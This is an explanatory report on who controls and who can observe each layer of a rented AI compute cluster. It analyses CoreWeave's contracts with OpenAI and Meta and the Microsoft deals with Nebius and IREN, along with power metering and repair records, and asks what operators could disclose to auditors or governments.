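# Who controls and who can observe a dedicated AI cluster: the operator and the AI lab

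## The layers of an AI cluster and the companies that run them

A dedicated AI cluster is a large group of AI chips reserved for one AI lab, which trains or runs AI models on them. The operator is the company that runs the machines for the lab or, in the most limited arrangement, only the building that houses them. In November 2026, for example, the cloud company TensorWave agreed to supply OpenAI, the lab behind ChatGPT, with 457 megawatts of capacity on AMD chips for six years (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity*). According to the data-centre directory Baxtel, TensorWave installs and operates the machines, and OpenAI is the only tenant.

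Financing is one reason labs rent. OpenAI spent much of 2025 trying to build its own data centres, but lenders reportedly offered much better terms when a more creditworthy company, such as the software and cloud firm Oracle, signed the lease (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*).

When an AI lab rents a cluster, knowledge of what happens in it is split between the lab and the operator. If a government or an auditor asks the operator what the lab does with the chips, how much the operator can truthfully answer depends on who controls each part of the cluster, who can observe it, and what the operator may do with its observations. The company that pays the power bill may be unable to see which program is running, and the people who wrote the program may never have entered the building. Because control and visibility differ from part to part, the cluster has to be examined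 layer by layer, starting with the power supply.

### From the power supply to the training code

The building, with its power and cooling, brings in electricity and carries out heat. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) lists the usual equipment: a connection to the grid, transformers, batteries, switchgear and backup generators on the electrical side, and chillers, pumps and cooling towers on the other. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, described how this works at a 150-megawatt site of Meta, the owner of Facebook, with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. Power flows from main switchboards, each good for about 3 megawatts, through smaller boards to panels that feed the racks. A panel can supply up to 197.5 kilowatts, and its sensor gives one figure for several racks together. Meta's engineers trust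 that figure more than the readings from the racks' own power supplies, which consistently come out too high. (Meta owns and runs everything at this site, so it has none of the divisions that a rented cluster has. That makes it a good place to see the layers themselves.)

Servers and chips do the arithmetic. A typical server holds eight Nvidia H100 chips joined by fast links, according to *Operational Risks in Grid Integration of Large Data Center Loads* (2025), and operators stack servers in racks. Newer designs spread one tightly linked group of chips over a whole rack or more. Meta's groups have 72 chips across two racks.

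Firmware is low-level code stored on a device to start it and control how it works. Chips, network cards and power supplies all have firmware. Each server also has a management controller, a small separate computer that can remotely monitor, restart and update the server.

Host software makes the AI chips available to programs. It runs on the host, the server that holds the chips, and includes the operating system, drivers and monitoring tools.

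The fabric is the fast network that joins the cluster's chips so thousands of them can work on one problem. At Meta's site, it gives each chip 800 gigabits per second. A separate, slower network handles general connections at 200 gigabits per second per chip.

The job scheduler is software that decides which program runs on which machines, and when. Slurm is a common one. A scheduler's logs record when each job entered the queue, started and ended, and what resources it received. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses such records from a 224-server research cluster.

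The top layer is the training code, the lab's own program, which defines the model, feeds it data and adjusts it. When the lab is serving a finished model to users, serving code replaces the training code.

### Training and inference

Training and inference are the two main things a lab does with a cluster, and they use the machines differently. To train a model, the program runs a batch of data through it, measures how wrong the output was, and slightly changes the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce the error. It repeats this a very large number of times. Training a big model on one chip would take far too long, so the lab divides each step among many chips. Every chip needs the updated parameters, so the chips have to combine their results before the next step can begin, and one slow chip holds up all the others. Ardestani and colleagues found that letting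 each rack manage its own power did not work for large training jobs because the stragglers slowed the entire job.

A cluster's power draw rises and falls as its chips compute, pause to exchange results, and compute again. During each pause, an H100's power falls by about 80% within milliseconds, according to *EasyRider* (2026), so a job on 50,000 chips might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as thousands of chips running at or near full power for several days to several months, and gives Meta's Llama 3 405B, trained on 16,000 H100s, as an example. The two descriptions differ mostly in timescale. A meter that averages over a minute would smooth out the pauses and show steady high power, while one that samples every few milliseconds would record the drops.

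Inference is the use of a finished model, or "serving deployed models to users" (*From Barrier to Bridge*, 2026). The load follows demand, because users send requests when they like and the operator of the service cannot delay most of them without annoying people. Nobody knows how much work a request will take until the model has finished its answer. A request needs far fewer chips than a large training run, and separate requests do not have to wait for one another. The same cluster can still do either training or inference, and Meta planned its power supply for pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data) only because that uses the most power.

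### The companies involved

An AI cluster involves more companies than the operator and the lab, often many more at a large site. The site owner holds the land and the building. The chip maker, usually Nvidia, sells the hardware and writes much of its firmware, so it still has influence after the sale. A maintenance contractor may do repairs in the operator's name. Lenders and investors provide money but rarely touch the machines.

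OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, has most of these layers. Siegler's *The Stargate Data Center Layer Cake* traces a chain from the bank JPMorgan through the builder Crusoe, the investor Blue Owl, Oracle, Nvidia and the investor SoftBank to OpenAI. According to *Unmentioned Stargate partner*, an investor-research page by Sacra, Crusoe builds and co-owns the site and leases it to Oracle, which will "operate" it and rents the computing to OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which tracks the construction from satellite images and filings, treats Oracle as the owner of the chips but not the operator of the facility. Epoch AI is the stronger source here, but the two may mostly be using "operate" differently, since one company can run the computers while another runs the cooling. When a contract or press release describes a site as "operated by" a company, it helps to check which parts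 the company runs.

The owner of a cluster does not always control its design. At a planned site in Milam County, Texas, SB Energy, which SoftBank and OpenAI have both invested in, builds and runs the campus. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI controls the design of the cluster, the racks, the cooling and the power system. OpenAI will therefore know a good deal about equipment it does not own.

Official forms do not yet record all of these companies. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires data-centre operators to report their energy use every year. It has separate entries for a site's owner and operator, but its list of identifying details has no entry for the customer.

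### Three arrangements

Operators and labs divide the layers in three main ways. In an operator-managed cluster, the operator runs the machines, the host software and the job scheduler, and the lab submits jobs. In a lab-managed cluster, the operator supplies working machines and the lab runs all the software on them. This usually means bare metal, which is whole physical machines with no operator software between the lab and the hardware. In a lab-owned cluster, the lab owns or leases the machines, and the operator supplies only the building, power and cooling.

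| Layer | Operator-managed | Lab-managed | Lab-owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, power, cooling | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Servers and chips | Operator | Operator | Lab |
| Firmware | Operator | Usually operator | Lab |
| Host software | Operator | Lab | Lab |
| Fabric | Operator | Usually operator | Lab |
| Job scheduler | Operator | Lab | Lab |
| Training code | Lab | Lab | Lab |

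The table gives a starting assumption for each layer, but the contract can set a different arrangement. Contracts are most likely to do so for the two cells with "usually", because a lab that runs its own software on rented machines has good reasons to want a say in the firmware and the network too.

The law has names for only parts of this scheme. The European regulation distinguishes a colocation data centre, where customers install and manage their own servers, from a co-hosting data centre, where the operator provides both the building and the computing equipment and customers run their own applications. IEA 4E's *Data centre EE policy workstream Activity 1* (2022), from an intergovernmental programme on energy-efficient equipment, had already made the same distinction, based on who is responsible for the building, the equipment and the software. Colocation is close to the lab-owned arrangement.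 Co-hosting combines the other two arrangements, although what the operator can see depends greatly on whether it runs the scheduler.

American definitions separate them better. *Executive Order 13984* (2021) distinguishes "managed" cloud services, where the provider is responsible for some system configuration or maintenance, from "unmanaged" ones, where it only has to keep the product available. It also distinguishes "dedicated" machines, which go whole to one customer, from machines that several customers share. In these terms, a lab-managed cluster is roughly unmanaged and dedicated. The fit is loose because repair counts as maintenance, and a bare-metal operator still repairs a lot of hardware.

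### Control, measurement, records and permission

A reader who knows the arrangement knows who runs each layer, but not yet what the operator could report, because running a layer is only one of four things that people tend to call "control". A landlord, for example, can read the electricity meter in the basement but may not enter the flat. He can cut off the supply, which affects the tenant at once. He can measure how much power the tenant uses, but he can't tell from the meter whether it went to an oven or a heater. Whether anyone can look up last March's figure depends on who recorded it, which may have been the power company rather than the landlord. The lease or a privacy law may also forbid him to give the figure to a newspaper.

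The same questions apply to each layer of a cluster:

- Who can change it?
- Who can measure it?
- Who keeps the record?
- Who is allowed to use or disclose what the record holds?

A company that controls a low layer of a cluster can affect everything above it, but only crudely. When a switchboard at Meta's site nears its limit, Meta lowers the power limit of every chip downstream, which slows the training job. An operator with the same control could slow or stop a lab's job without knowing what the job was, but it could not use that control to make the chips compute something else.

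A sensor on the electrical panel can measure power no matter who owns the racks, but companies do not always record everything they could measure. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* studies a research cluster whose power recorder covered only chips that were running a job, so the paper assumes 40 watts for each idle chip. It also compares the power data with the scheduler's logs. In the typical minute, both covered the same number of chips, but in up to a tenth of minutes the power data covered less than 86% of the chips that the scheduler had assigned. An auditor who compares an operator's power data with a lab's scheduler logs should expect similar gaps even if both companies are honest.

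Companies that have to report data often don't hold it themselves. European colocation operators must report on equipment that belongs to their customers, and EUDCA, their industry association, complains that they have no real way of affecting how efficiently it runs. The regulation lets operators collect figures from customers. The colocation company Equinix, in *European Union Energy Efficiency Directive (EED)*, describes a tool it opened in January 2025 for customers to submit these figures. Some customers have refused to share their data, according to the Uptime Institute (2025), a data-centre advisory body. The requests are for energy and traffic statistics, and an AI lab would presumably guard the details of its training runs more closely.

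Every operator keeps billing records, which writers on AI governance have emphasized. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that data-centre operators naturally know how much computing their customers use, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) counts billing records among the monitoring tools that already partly exist. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) adds that the type of hardware and the hours of use can show whether a customer could have run a given workload, such as pre-training above a certain size.

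Billing records are good evidence of whether a customer who rents chips by the hour could have run a large training job, but they are much weaker evidence for a dedicated cluster. They count chip-hours, meaning one chip used or reserved for one hour, and a lab that reserves a whole cluster pays for the reservation. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene holds computing power equal to 1,019,000 H100s. If OpenAI has reserved all of it, the total for a 30-day month would be about 734 million H100-hours, whether the chips train a model, answer users or sit idle. Training Llama 3 405B took 16,000 H100s, under 2% of that capacity, so OpenAI could have run a large training job in every month of the contract. The bill still sets a useful upper limit on the computing the lab did there, but evidence of what it did within that limit has to come from other layers.

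An operator with physical access to a server could in principle copy what is on its disks, but its contract may forbid this. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement*, under which the cloud company rents bare-metal servers to OpenAI, bars it from accessing or disclosing the data OpenAI stores on them, except where the law or a binding demand from a regulator requires it. CoreWeave may therefore have to give a regulator information that it must withhold from a journalist.

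## What the contract lets the operator see and do

The effect of CoreWeave's duty to leave OpenAI's stored data alone depends on the other clauses in their agreement. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, signed the agreement, titled "Bare Metal Environment", in May 2025. CoreWeave later filed a copy with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It is a master services agreement, which sets the general terms and leaves the number of chips, the dates and the prices to separate order forms.

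CoreWeave's agreement with Meta is a good comparison because the operator is the same. The companies signed it in December 2023, and CoreWeave filed it in September 2025. Its terms still apply. According to CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), Meta placed a new order under it in March 2026, as part of a commitment of about $21 billion that runs to 2032.

### Where the dividing line runs

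The OpenAI agreement defines two parts of the cluster. "CoreWeave Systems" are the equipment and other systems that CoreWeave uses to provide the service. The "Customer Environment" is whatever OpenAI, or someone acting for it, deploys or manages on top of them.

The boundary between CoreWeave's systems and the Customer Environment depends on who manages each component, wherever it sits. A disk in a rented server belongs to CoreWeave, but the files on it fall within the Customer Environment. If OpenAI installs its own job scheduler on the machines, the scheduler and its logs fall there too, because under the agreement everything created in the Customer Environment is customer data. Those logs would be the best record for an auditor who wanted to know what ran and when, but CoreWeave may not open them, even though they are stored on its machines.

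The Meta agreement has no Customer Environment, and under it CoreWeave may supply platform and container services as well as infrastructure. A container is a program packaged with the files it needs, and a container service is the software that places containers on machines and starts them. If CoreWeave runs that software for Meta, CoreWeave's own records will show which container ran where and for how long, and the cluster would be operator-managed, or close to it. But Meta could also order machines without these services under the same terms, and the order forms, which would show what it ordered, are confidential.

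The table sets the two agreements side by side, with clause numbers in brackets.

| Subject | OpenAI agreement (May 2025) | Meta agreement (December 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Bare metal infrastructure (1(p)) | Infrastructure, platform and container services (1(s)) |
| Changes to the service | CoreWeave needs OpenAI's written consent to change a technical specification (2(b)) | CoreWeave may change or remove features, and must make reasonable efforts to give notice (2(b)) |
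| Repair | CoreWeave's technicians fix compute and networking on site (2(c)) | CoreWeave maintains the service under its own policy (2(c)) |
| Suspension | Only for a legal order or binding regulatory demand, an agreed outage, an event beyond CoreWeave's control, unpaid bills, or at OpenAI's request (2(d), 11(a)) | At CoreWeave's discretion for emergency maintenance or the security of its systems; also for a legal demand or unpaid bills (2(d), 12(a)) |
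| Access to customer data | Only to comply with the law or a binding demand (4(a)) | To provide the service or comply with the law (4(d)); a separate right of access covers security, fraud, technical faults and support (3(d)) |
| Checking data for legal problems | No obligation and no right (4(d)) | No obligation (4(d)) |
| Statistics | Only on CoreWeave's own performance (4(i)) | CoreWeave may monitor Meta's use and compile statistics that contain no customer data (6(c)) |
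| Legal compulsion | CoreWeave may disclose the minimum the law requires, and must try to warn OpenAI (6(d)) | Much the same (7(d)) |
| Internet traffic | OpenAI accepts that CoreWeave does not control or monitor it (7(c)) | No matching statement |
| Unlawful use | CoreWeave may claim an indemnity but may not terminate (9(c)) | A breach, for which CoreWeave may terminate if it is material and Meta does not cure it (3(a), 3(c), 11(b)) |

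### Repair, suspension and unlawful use

CoreWeave's staff do the physical repairs on OpenAI's cluster, a service the industry calls "smart hands". The two companies agree on a ticketing process for faults, so CoreWeave has a dated list of the machines and network parts that failed. The agreement lets CoreWeave keep data on error rates and response times for its own purposes.

OpenAI has a say over hardware it does not own. CoreWeave may swap a part for an equivalent one, but it needs OpenAI's written consent for any substitution that would change a technical specification. The order forms define what counts as a technical specification, so the reach of this veto is unknown. If it covered firmware versions or network settings, OpenAI would have real control over layers that CoreWeave nominally runs.

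CoreWeave has much less power to switch off the cluster than its physical position suggests. If software on the rented machines began to attack CoreWeave's own network, the Meta agreement would let CoreWeave cut access at once, on its own judgement, to protect its systems. The OpenAI agreement has no such provision. CoreWeave would have to ask OpenAI to act, or find some basis in the security exhibit, which the agreement describes as providing for suspension at OpenAI's request.

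A government that wants CoreWeave to suspend OpenAI's service also needs either a law-enforcement order, subpoena or injunction that expressly requires the suspension, or a legally binding demand from a regulator with oversight authority over CoreWeave or its affiliates. A demand from an agency that supervised AI developers but had no authority over cloud companies would not qualify. That agency would have to go through a court or go to OpenAI directly.

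The clause on unlawful use restricts CoreWeave more than the limits on suspension do. OpenAI must obey the law and follow CoreWeave's acceptable use policy. If OpenAI violates either, CoreWeave's only remedy is indemnification, which means OpenAI covers CoreWeave's costs when a third party sues. CoreWeave may not end the agreement or an order over the violation. Consistent with this, the list of documents whose violation counts as a material breach leaves out the acceptable use policy. CoreWeave redacted the description of the claims that OpenAI must cover, but the clause on liability limits shows that the indemnity extends to unlawful use and policy violations, and that the general cap on damages does not apply to it.

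OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to want this, since a lab that depends on a cluster for a long training run or for serving its users does not want to lose it over a disputed reading of a policy. But it is a problem for oversight proposals such as *Governing Through the Cloud*, which treat the cloud company as a possible point of enforcement. Under this contract, the cloud company has given up the power to enforce its own rules by withdrawing service. It also has little reason to look for violations, since the most it could do about one is seek payment from OpenAI after somebody sues.

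Meta did not get the same protection. Under its agreement, use that violates the law or the policy is a breach, and CoreWeave may terminate if Meta does not cure a material breach in time.

### Data, algorithms and traffic

The agreement bars CoreWeave from intercepting OpenAI's data as well as opening it, so the ban covers both files on a disk and data in transit. CoreWeave owns the switches that carry traffic between the chips, but copying the contents of that traffic would break the agreement.

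Flow records are harder to classify. A flow record gives the sender, receiver, time and size of a transfer without its contents, and CoreWeave's own switches would generate it, so it is probably not customer data. It looks more like the "meta-data" that the statistics clause governs, so CoreWeave may keep it only within that clause's limits.

A separate restriction in the OpenAI agreement may matter more for anyone hoping to infer what a lab is doing. CoreWeave may not, directly or indirectly, attempt to derive the source code or underlying algorithms of any part of the Customer Environment. Contracts often include such a ban to stop a customer from copying a supplier's software. The Meta agreement restricts only the customer, but the OpenAI agreement binds both sides. An engineer who worked out from network patterns how OpenAI splits a model across chips would arguably be deriving an algorithm,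 while one who merely noticed that a large job was running would not, on an ordinary reading. Because it is a short step from noticing to deriving, a cautious company lawyer would tell the engineer to stop well before that point.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, CoreWeave has no obligation "(or right)" to assess OpenAI's data to identify information subject to particular legal requirements. The equivalent clause in Meta's agreement omits "(or right)". The practical gap is smaller than the wording suggests, because CoreWeave may open Meta's data only to provide the service or to comply with the law, and a general search for illegal material serves neither purpose. Still, a CoreWeave employee who came across something alarming while fixing a technical fault could plausibly have had permission to look at Meta's data, but is very unlikely to have had permission to look at OpenAI's.

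In a disclaimer of warranties, OpenAI "acknowledges" that CoreWeave does not control or monitor the transfer of data over the internet. This sentence is meant to protect CoreWeave if data goes astray. It is not a promise to keep no traffic logs, and it does not mention the fabric inside the cluster. Elsewhere the agreement requires CoreWeave to monitor its own systems for break-in attempts and suspicious activity, which it could hardly do without some record of connections from outside. An auditor should therefore ask which logs exist at the edge of the network.

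### What the statistics clause leaves

The clause on statistics is the most important part of the OpenAI agreement for an outsider who wants to learn something from the operator. CoreWeave may not collect or compile statistics, performance information or metadata on the operation of the service, except data about its own performance. The agreement's examples are uptime, availability, response times, service performance, error rates, capacity utilisation, security events and support response times. Even this data must not include, or "be sufficient to enable the discovery of", customer data or OpenAI's confidential information.

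The agreement does not define "capacity utilization." It could mean the share of reserved machines that CoreWeave has in working order, which would not show what OpenAI does with them. It could also mean how busy the chips are, and whether tracking that breaks the limit depends on how much detail CoreWeave records.

A cluster of 10,000 chips that averages 85% use over a 30-day month uses 6.12 million chip-hours. That total could come from one job on 8,500 chips for the whole month, one job on all 10,000 chips for 25.5 days, or many thousands of small, unrelated jobs. The monthly average therefore reveals almost nothing beyond the amount of computing, so CoreWeave could reasonably keep that figure.

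If CoreWeave kept the same measurement for every server, every minute, the record might show 1,000 servers becoming busy together, running for three weeks and stopping together. An analyst could multiply the number of chips by the hours and by the speed of each chip to get an upper estimate of the arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in the run. OpenAI surely regards the size of an unannounced training run as confidential, and the agreement's definition of confidential information includes what a party learns through "inspection or observation". On this reading, the clause forbids the detailed record because it would be informative, so CoreWeave's right to collect statistics gets weaker as they become more useful to an auditor.

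The limit can arguably be read more loosely. CoreWeave has to find failing chips and keep the network fast, and monthly averages are too coarse for that. A competent operator would use minute-by-minute error and performance data, and the agreement expressly lists error rates and service performance among the permitted categories. The same file could therefore fall within a permitted category and still be detailed enough to breach the limit. The clause also does not specify whether to judge each set of statistics alone or all of them together. Power readings, traffic counts and repair tickets may each be harmless but reveal a training run when combined. New York law governs the agreement, and it is hard to predict how a New York court would apply the limit.

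Of the four questions about each layer, the statistics clause affects the one about what is recorded. CoreWeave may be able to measure something that it is not allowed to record. If a government later asks for last March's figures, CoreWeave could truthfully answer that it has none.

Meta's contract gives CoreWeave much more freedom. CoreWeave may monitor Meta's use of the service and compile statistics from its logs, which CoreWeave then owns. It may use these statistics for any internal business purpose, and otherwise as the law allows, provided they do not identify Meta, its users or its confidential information. So CoreWeave could lawfully build a detailed picture of activity on Meta's cluster for its own planning, though it might not be allowed to share that picture with anyone else.

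### What CoreWeave may tell a government

A public research institute with no legal powers could send CoreWeave a questionnaire about the OpenAI cluster, asking how many chips it contains, how busy they are, and whether OpenAI trained a large model on them last quarter.

CoreWeave could answer the question about chips only with information that is already public. The terms of every order form are confidential, and the existence of the agreement was also confidential at first. Information that becomes generally known without a breach is no longer confidential, so CoreWeave can repeat what is in its press releases, such as the total value of its OpenAI deals, about $22.4 billion (CoreWeave, 2025). It would need OpenAI's agreement to disclose an unpublished chip count.

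The agreement lets CoreWeave collect a monthly utilisation figure, but that does not give it permission to publish the figure. If the figure reflects what CoreWeave observed of OpenAI's activity, it is probably OpenAI's confidential information. CoreWeave has a stronger claim to its own uptime figures, because the agreement treats information about the service itself as CoreWeave's. From those, the institute could learn how reliable the machines were, but not what they were used for.

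CoreWeave has no right to examine the training data and may not try to derive the algorithms. An engineer may still have a good idea of the training from the power draw, but CoreWeave could not volunteer it, because it also came from observation.

All of this changes if OpenAI consents, but OpenAI then decides which facts the operator may confirm. A voluntary report from CoreWeave would either add little to the public record or contain what OpenAI had approved. An approved report would still have some value because the operator could check the lab's figure for installed chips against its own inventory, but it would not provide a check on anything the lab chose to leave out.

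Meta's agreement looks more open. One clause allows CoreWeave to look at information and pass it to a government body for any of four reasons: a court order or subpoena, a credible security risk, fraud or a technical problem, or a support request. Read literally, this would allow CoreWeave to approach a government unprompted about a security risk. It would also allow CoreWeave to tell a government about a support request, which makes no sense. The clause was more likely meant to let CoreWeave look at information for all four reasons but disclose it to a government only when the law compels it.

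Another clause supports the narrower reading. Unless the law requires it, CoreWeave may not make statements to third parties, including regulators, about matters concerning Meta's information without Meta's written approval. The agreement defines that information as practically everything CoreWeave obtains in connection with the contract. The clause appears under the heading of security breaches, so CoreWeave could argue that it applies only to breaches. But CoreWeave has also promised not to confirm or comment on any information about Meta or the agreement, public or otherwise. That leaves anonymous statistics, such as average utilisation across all of CoreWeave's customers, but so few customers are of Meta's size that even these could point to one of them.

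A binding legal demand lifts most of these restrictions in stages. CoreWeave first takes its lawyers' advice on whether the law compels disclosure. The agreement permits disclosure of customer data to comply with a law, a subpoena, a law-enforcement demand, or a binding demand from a regulator with authority over CoreWeave, and of other confidential information to comply with an order from any court or competent government body. CoreWeave must then try to warn OpenAI, if the law allows it, so that OpenAI can challenge the demand or seek a protective order limiting who may see the material. After consulting OpenAI, CoreWeave discloses only the part that its lawyers think the law requires, and tries to have the government treat that part as confidential.

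The wording of the demand therefore matters a lot. If a regulator asks for "information on large training runs", CoreWeave may reply that it holds none. But it might have server-level power readings, repair tickets and connection logs, which the regulator could request for a specific period. Reporting laws, covered in a later section, have the same problem.

Legal compulsion can override a contractual ban on disclosure, but it cannot recover records that CoreWeave never kept. The OpenAI agreement makes an explicit exception for legal requirements in its clauses on data access and disclosure, but not in the clause that limits the collection of statistics. A statute that required CoreWeave to collect those statistics would presumably override the contract, as valid laws generally do. An agency that could only demand existing documents would get only what the contract had allowed CoreWeave to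 save. Even a full copy of OpenAI's disks would be unreadable if OpenAI had encrypted them and kept the keys.

### What the public copies leave out

CoreWeave replaced parts of the OpenAI agreement with asterisks, and several of these conclusions could change if the missing text became public. One gap affects the ban on deriving OpenAI's algorithms. The ban has an exception for development work that the two companies agree to do together, but the surrounding text is incomplete. If CoreWeave's engineers help OpenAI tune software for a new chip, they may learn far more about OpenAI's training runs than an ordinary operator would, though what they learned would still be confidential.

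The exhibits are a bigger gap, because the filed copy includes only the titles of the maintenance policy, the security standards, the acceptable use policy and the others. Rules on remote access to a broken server would naturally be in the maintenance policy. The security standards contain the "zero retention" policy for customer data and probably something on logs. In the OpenAI agreement, the exhibits prevail over the main text if the two conflict, so an unpublished page could override the clauses quoted above. In the Meta agreement, the main text prevails over the exhibits, which makes the published copy a safer guide. In both agreements, the order forms prevail over everything else.

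In the filing that accompanied its OpenAI agreement, CoreWeave (2025) committed to give the SEC the redacted passages on request, so the SEC can see more of the contract than the public can. Whether other agencies can see those passages depends on the rules for sharing such material.

The May 2025 terms may also not cover everything CoreWeave does for OpenAI. A CoreWeave loan document refers to a different master services agreement with OpenAI, dated 7 March 2025 and since amended. CoreWeave announced its first and largest OpenAI deal, worth up to $11.9 billion, in the same month. The March agreement may well govern that deal, and its clauses on data and statistics may be different. *CoreWeave Inc*, in the company filings database BamSEC, lists another master services agreement among the filed contracts but doesn't show the customer's name. Anyone assessing a particular cluster therefore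 needs to know first which agreement its order form belongs to.

### Microsoft's contracts with Nebius and IREN

Most published accounts of such contracts reveal little about what the operator can see. Nebius' *Report of Foreign Private Issuer* (2025) summarises a five-year agreement under which Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, supplies Microsoft with dedicated AI chips in Vineland, New Jersey, for about $17.4 billion. The summary covers delivery dates, service levels, damages and termination, but not monitoring, access to data or suspension.

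Nebius's termination terms look closer to the Meta pattern. Either side may end the agreement over a material breach that the other fails to remedy within 60 days, and the summary includes no exception for unlawful use. That absence is weak evidence, because a summary of a few paragraphs could easily omit such an exception.

According to The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal* (2026), Microsoft owes the committed payments whether or not it uses the chips, so Nebius's invoices, like other bills for a reserved cluster, don't show how much Microsoft used them. But Microsoft can also claim service credits, or drop part of the capacity, if Nebius misses its uptime targets. Settling such a claim requires a record of when the machines were available. Nebius very probably keeps one, and an auditor could ask for it.

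IREN, a data-centre company, has a similar deal with Microsoft. TechInformed's *Microsoft signs $9.7 billion IREN deal for Nvidia GB300 capacity* describes about 200 megawatts of Nvidia chips in four buildings at Childress, Texas, with a 20% prepayment on each instalment of capacity. In IREN's announcement, Microsoft executive Jonathan Tinter credits the company with running an AI cloud "from data centers to GPU stack". That could mean that IREN runs the host software for Microsoft and sees much of what happens on the chips. It could equally be general praise for IREN's business, with Microsoft running every program on its reserved machines itself.

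## Power, cooling and hardware repair

In all three arrangements the operator runs the building, even when the lab owns every machine in it. An operator whose contract bars it from seeing the software still knows how much electricity the cluster uses. If it also supplies the machines, it knows which ones it repaired and when.

### From the grid to the rack

A large AI campus connects to the grid at very few points. *From Barrier to Bridge* describes campuses that draw hundreds of megawatts, or even several gigawatts, through a single substation. The electric utility compares a site's planned and actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, according to a 2025 paper by engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia (Choukse, Warrier et al., *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*). A site that strays too far from its plan may have to pay a penalty or reduce its load. The utility therefore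 has its own record of the site's consumption, which an auditor can compare with the operator's.

The utility's meter can't measure the machines' power use during a grid outage, because batteries and backup generators sit between the meter and the machines. If the grid fails, the batteries take over until the generators start, so the chips can keep working while the utility's meter reads zero. During that time, the only meters that record the machines' power use are the operator's, inside the building.

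At the Meta site described earlier, power passes through 60 main switchboards, three in each of 20 data halls. Ardestani and colleagues planned for each board to give 2.7 megawatts to computing equipment and 0.3 megawatts to cooling and other mechanical systems. On hot days cooling briefly took more than that. A GB200 chip can draw 1.2 kilowatts, which is too much for air cooling alone. The building had no central liquid supply, so Meta used extra floor space to put two liquid-cooling racks beside each rack of chips. In a building with a central liquid supply, the operator can measure the coolant's flow and temperature rise. Nearly all the electricity a rack uses turns into heat, so those measurements give a second estimate of its power.

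The table shows where power meters usually sit. The intervals for panels and racks come from Meta, and the other two come from Choukse and colleagues.

| Meter | What it covers | How often | Who holds the readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Whole site, including cooling | Compared with the plan every 5 to 15 minutes | Utility and operator |
| Electrical panel | Several racks | As often as every 3 seconds | Operator |
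| Rack power supply | One rack | One-second averages, logged every few seconds | Whoever runs the racks |
| Chip | One chip | Every 1 to 100 milliseconds | Whoever runs the host software |

On a lab-managed cluster, the lab therefore has the most detailed readings. The operator may also be able to get some of them through the management controller, which the next section covers.

The rack readings also need correcting, because they come out too high at Meta's site. Meta's engineers now take the 70th percentile of each minute's readings, the value that 70% of them fall below, because it comes closest to the panel sensor's reading. An operator that adds up raw rack readings will overstate the cluster's power, so an auditor should ask whether the operator made a similar correction.

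### From chips to megawatts

Epoch AI estimates a cluster's peak power by multiplying the chip's rated power by the number of chips, by 1.82 to account for the rest of the computing equipment, and by the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of total site power to computing power. The 1.82 comes from the specifications of an Nvidia H100 server, so it may not suit other designs.

An H100 is rated at 700 watts. With its share of processors, switches and storage, it needs about 1,270 watts. Epoch AI estimates that a whole site uses 20–50% more power than its computing equipment, which brings the total to between 1.5 and 1.9 kilowatts per chip. A site with a 100-megawatt connection could therefore run roughly 52,000 to 65,000 H100s at full power.

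Using Meta's planning figures, Ardestani and colleagues calculated that 150 megawatts, apparently excluding the building's cooling, would support 108,000 H100s. That is about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, within 10% of Epoch AI's figure before cooling.

The same 150 megawatts would support 74,000 GB200 chips at their full 1,200 watts, or 86,000 if Meta limited each to 960 watts. (Meta installed slightly fewer, partly because of limits in its network switches.) The 86,000 GB200s would do 1.9 times as much training work as the 108,000 H100s. Someone who knows only a site's power can therefore estimate the number of chips fairly well, but may be wrong about their computing capacity by a factor of two. The operator can make a closer estimate if it knows the chip model, which it does whenever it supplies the machines.

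Power limits add a smaller error. According to Meta's simulations, lowering a GB200's limit from 1,200 to 900 watts cuts its power by 25% but its performance by only 12%, which raises performance per watt by about 17%. An upper bound on computing based on power use has to allow for this, or a lab could exceed it by lowering its chips' power limits.

Epoch AI finds that AI data centres typically average 60–80% of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Multiplying the size of a site's grid connection by the hours in a year would therefore overstate its electricity use by a quarter to two-thirds.

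### One failed chip, from fault to return

If the memory on one chip fails in the middle of a training run on a lab-managed cluster, the program on that chip stops, and thousands of others soon stop too because they are waiting for its results. The lab usually notices first. Finding the failed chip is harder because every chip in the job has stalled.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes how Meta finds the server responsible for a failure. A tool collects data from every chip every 5 to 20 seconds and traces which chips are waiting for which others until it finds one that isn't waiting for any other. The team caused about 1,500 failures to test the tool, and it identified the right server in 97.8% of them. The tool needs data from the software that passes results between chips. On a lab-managed cluster that software belongs to the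 lab, so the operator could not run such a tool by itself.

Nvidia's *Break-Fix Architecture* divides the work similarly. While a customer has the machine, the customer runs regular health checks from inside it and reports to the repair system, though the operator also runs some checks of its own. Once the operator takes the machine back, it handles the rest of the repair. The reasons for this division are partly technical, because many checks need the chip's driver, and Nvidia notes that some information is available only at one level of the software.

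The lab will probably try a restart before reporting a failure. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures, cites a study of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures. In a separate study of a 256-chip cluster, the figure was 73%. When a restart works, there is no repair and probably no ticket, so the operator's repair log will list fewer failures than the lab experienced.

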